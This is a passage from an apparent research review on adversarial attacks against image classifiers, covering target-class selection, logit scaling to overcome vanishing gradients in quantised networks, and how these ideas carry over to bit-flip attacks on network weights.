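AutoAttack (Croce and Hein, 2020) is a standard set of four attacks, two of which are targeted. Each targeted attack tries nine target classes with 100 iterations per class, which is nine times as many iterations as a single untargeted run of that length. AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of 13 published networks to more than ten points below the reported figures, but this result combines all four attacks and does not isolate the benefit of targets.

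Trying the most promising target classes first can reduce computation. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) chooses targets by assuming that the network is almost linear around the image, so the easiest class depends on both how far its logit trails and how fast it can catch up. A class that trails by 2 and gains 1 per unit of change needs 2 units, while one that trails by 1 and gains 0.2 needs 5. The attack beat AutoAttack on several robust CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks and ran more than five times as fast. An evaluator of weight attacks could rank target classes similarly on datasets such as TinyImageNet, where trying all 200 classes would be slow.

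### Quantised networks that only look robust

The cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes when a network is confident and correct, which has made some networks look more robust to input attacks than they are. In *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) attacked CIFAR-10 images on networks whose weights were all −1 or 1. A standard gradient attack reduced an ordinary ResNet-18's accuracy to zero, but left the binary version at 26.98%, or 17.91% after 20 restarts. A VGG-16 with binary weights and activations (the outputs of its layers) was still 59.26% accurate after 20 restarts.

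Two checks suggested that the attack was failing, not that the networks were robust. Running it for more iterations did not help, and pictures altered to fool an ordinary network fooled the binary one more often than a direct attack did. Gupta and Ajanthan then multiplied all the logits by a positive number β before the softmax. This leaves every prediction unchanged but alters the gradient:

gradient = β · (p(β) − y) · J

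J is the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the input, and p(β) is the softmax output after the logits are scaled by β. If β is too large, p − y vanishes on a correctly classified image, and if it is too small, the factor β makes the whole gradient tiny. With a suitable β, the attacks succeeded on nearly every image.

For example, if a three-class network outputs logits of 20, 0 and 0, the derivative for the true class's logit is about −4 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic can round to zero. With β = 0.1, the softmax output for the true class is 0.79 and the derivative is about −0.02, which is about five million times larger.

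Yu and colleagues analyse rounding error in untargeted and targeted attacks, both before and after they succeed. When the network is confident, an untargeted attack's gradient is tiny before the attack succeeds, while a targeted attack's gradient becomes tiny only afterwards. Rounding is therefore most likely to stop an attack that is untargeted and has not yet done any damage.

Their remedy divides the logits by the gap between the two highest and multiplies them by a constant t, chosen to minimise the worst-case relative error. Before an untargeted attack succeeds, this means making the main term of the gradient as large as possible. An earlier version of the loss used t = 1. With two classes, the main term is proportional to t/(1 + eᵗ), which peaks at t ≈ 1.28, about 4% above its value at t = 1. With ten classes, if the nine wrong ones tie, the peak is at t ≈ 2.1 and is 43% above the value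 at t = 1. Yu and colleagues report stronger attacks than with the earlier losses on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Untargeted weight attacks face the same problem, although normalisation can restore the length of any gradient that is not exactly zero.

Unlike normalisation, scaling the logits would change how much each image in the batch contributes to the gradient. If a two-class network misclassifies one image by a logit gap of 5 and classifies another correctly by the same gap, the misclassified image's logit gradient is about 148 times as large as the other's. Dividing all the logits by ten reduces this ratio to about 1.6. In an untargeted weight attack with scaled logits, a smaller share of the gradient would therefore come from images that the network already gets wrong. This experiment would be easy to run, and if scaling closed most of the gap between untargeted and constant-target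 attacks, that would mean the gap is largely due to the loss function.

### One image against a shared set of weights

Extra runs help an input attacker more than a weight attacker. Suppose three runs each fool a different third of the test images. An evaluator of input attacks counts every image as fooled, because each image can have its own perturbation. In a weight attack, each run produces one set of bit flips for all the images, so the best run reaches only 33% error. Combining the three sets might fool more images, but could exceed the bit budget. The gains from MultiTargeted and AutoAttack are therefore weak evidence of how much trying more targets would improve a weight attack.

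Experiments on input attacks may also understate the benefit of a fixed target. In a weight attack, the gradients from different images can partly cancel, and using the same fixed target for every image reduces this. An attack on one image has only one true label, so this cancellation does not occur.

The proof for linear classifiers only partly applies to attacks on weights. If the attacker changes only the logit layer, the sum of the gaps z_t − z_y over a batch is linear in the weights, and each flip adds a fixed amount to it regardless of the other flips. The discrete constraint therefore doesn't complicate the attack, because the attacker can calculate the best flip for each weight and take the ε most effective, with no learning rate, momentum or restarts. However, although a positive gap guarantees a misclassification for a single image, the largest total gap over a batch need not give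 the highest error. For example, gaps of 10 and −1 on two images have a larger sum than gaps of 1 and 1, but mean one misclassification instead of two.

Weight attacks also need a form of transfer, because flips found on a small batch of images have to work on other images. Dong and colleagues compare transfer between networks to a trained model's ability to handle new data, and momentum might likewise help flips work on images outside the search batch. Measuring the error on the search batch and on other images, with and without momentum, would show whether it does.
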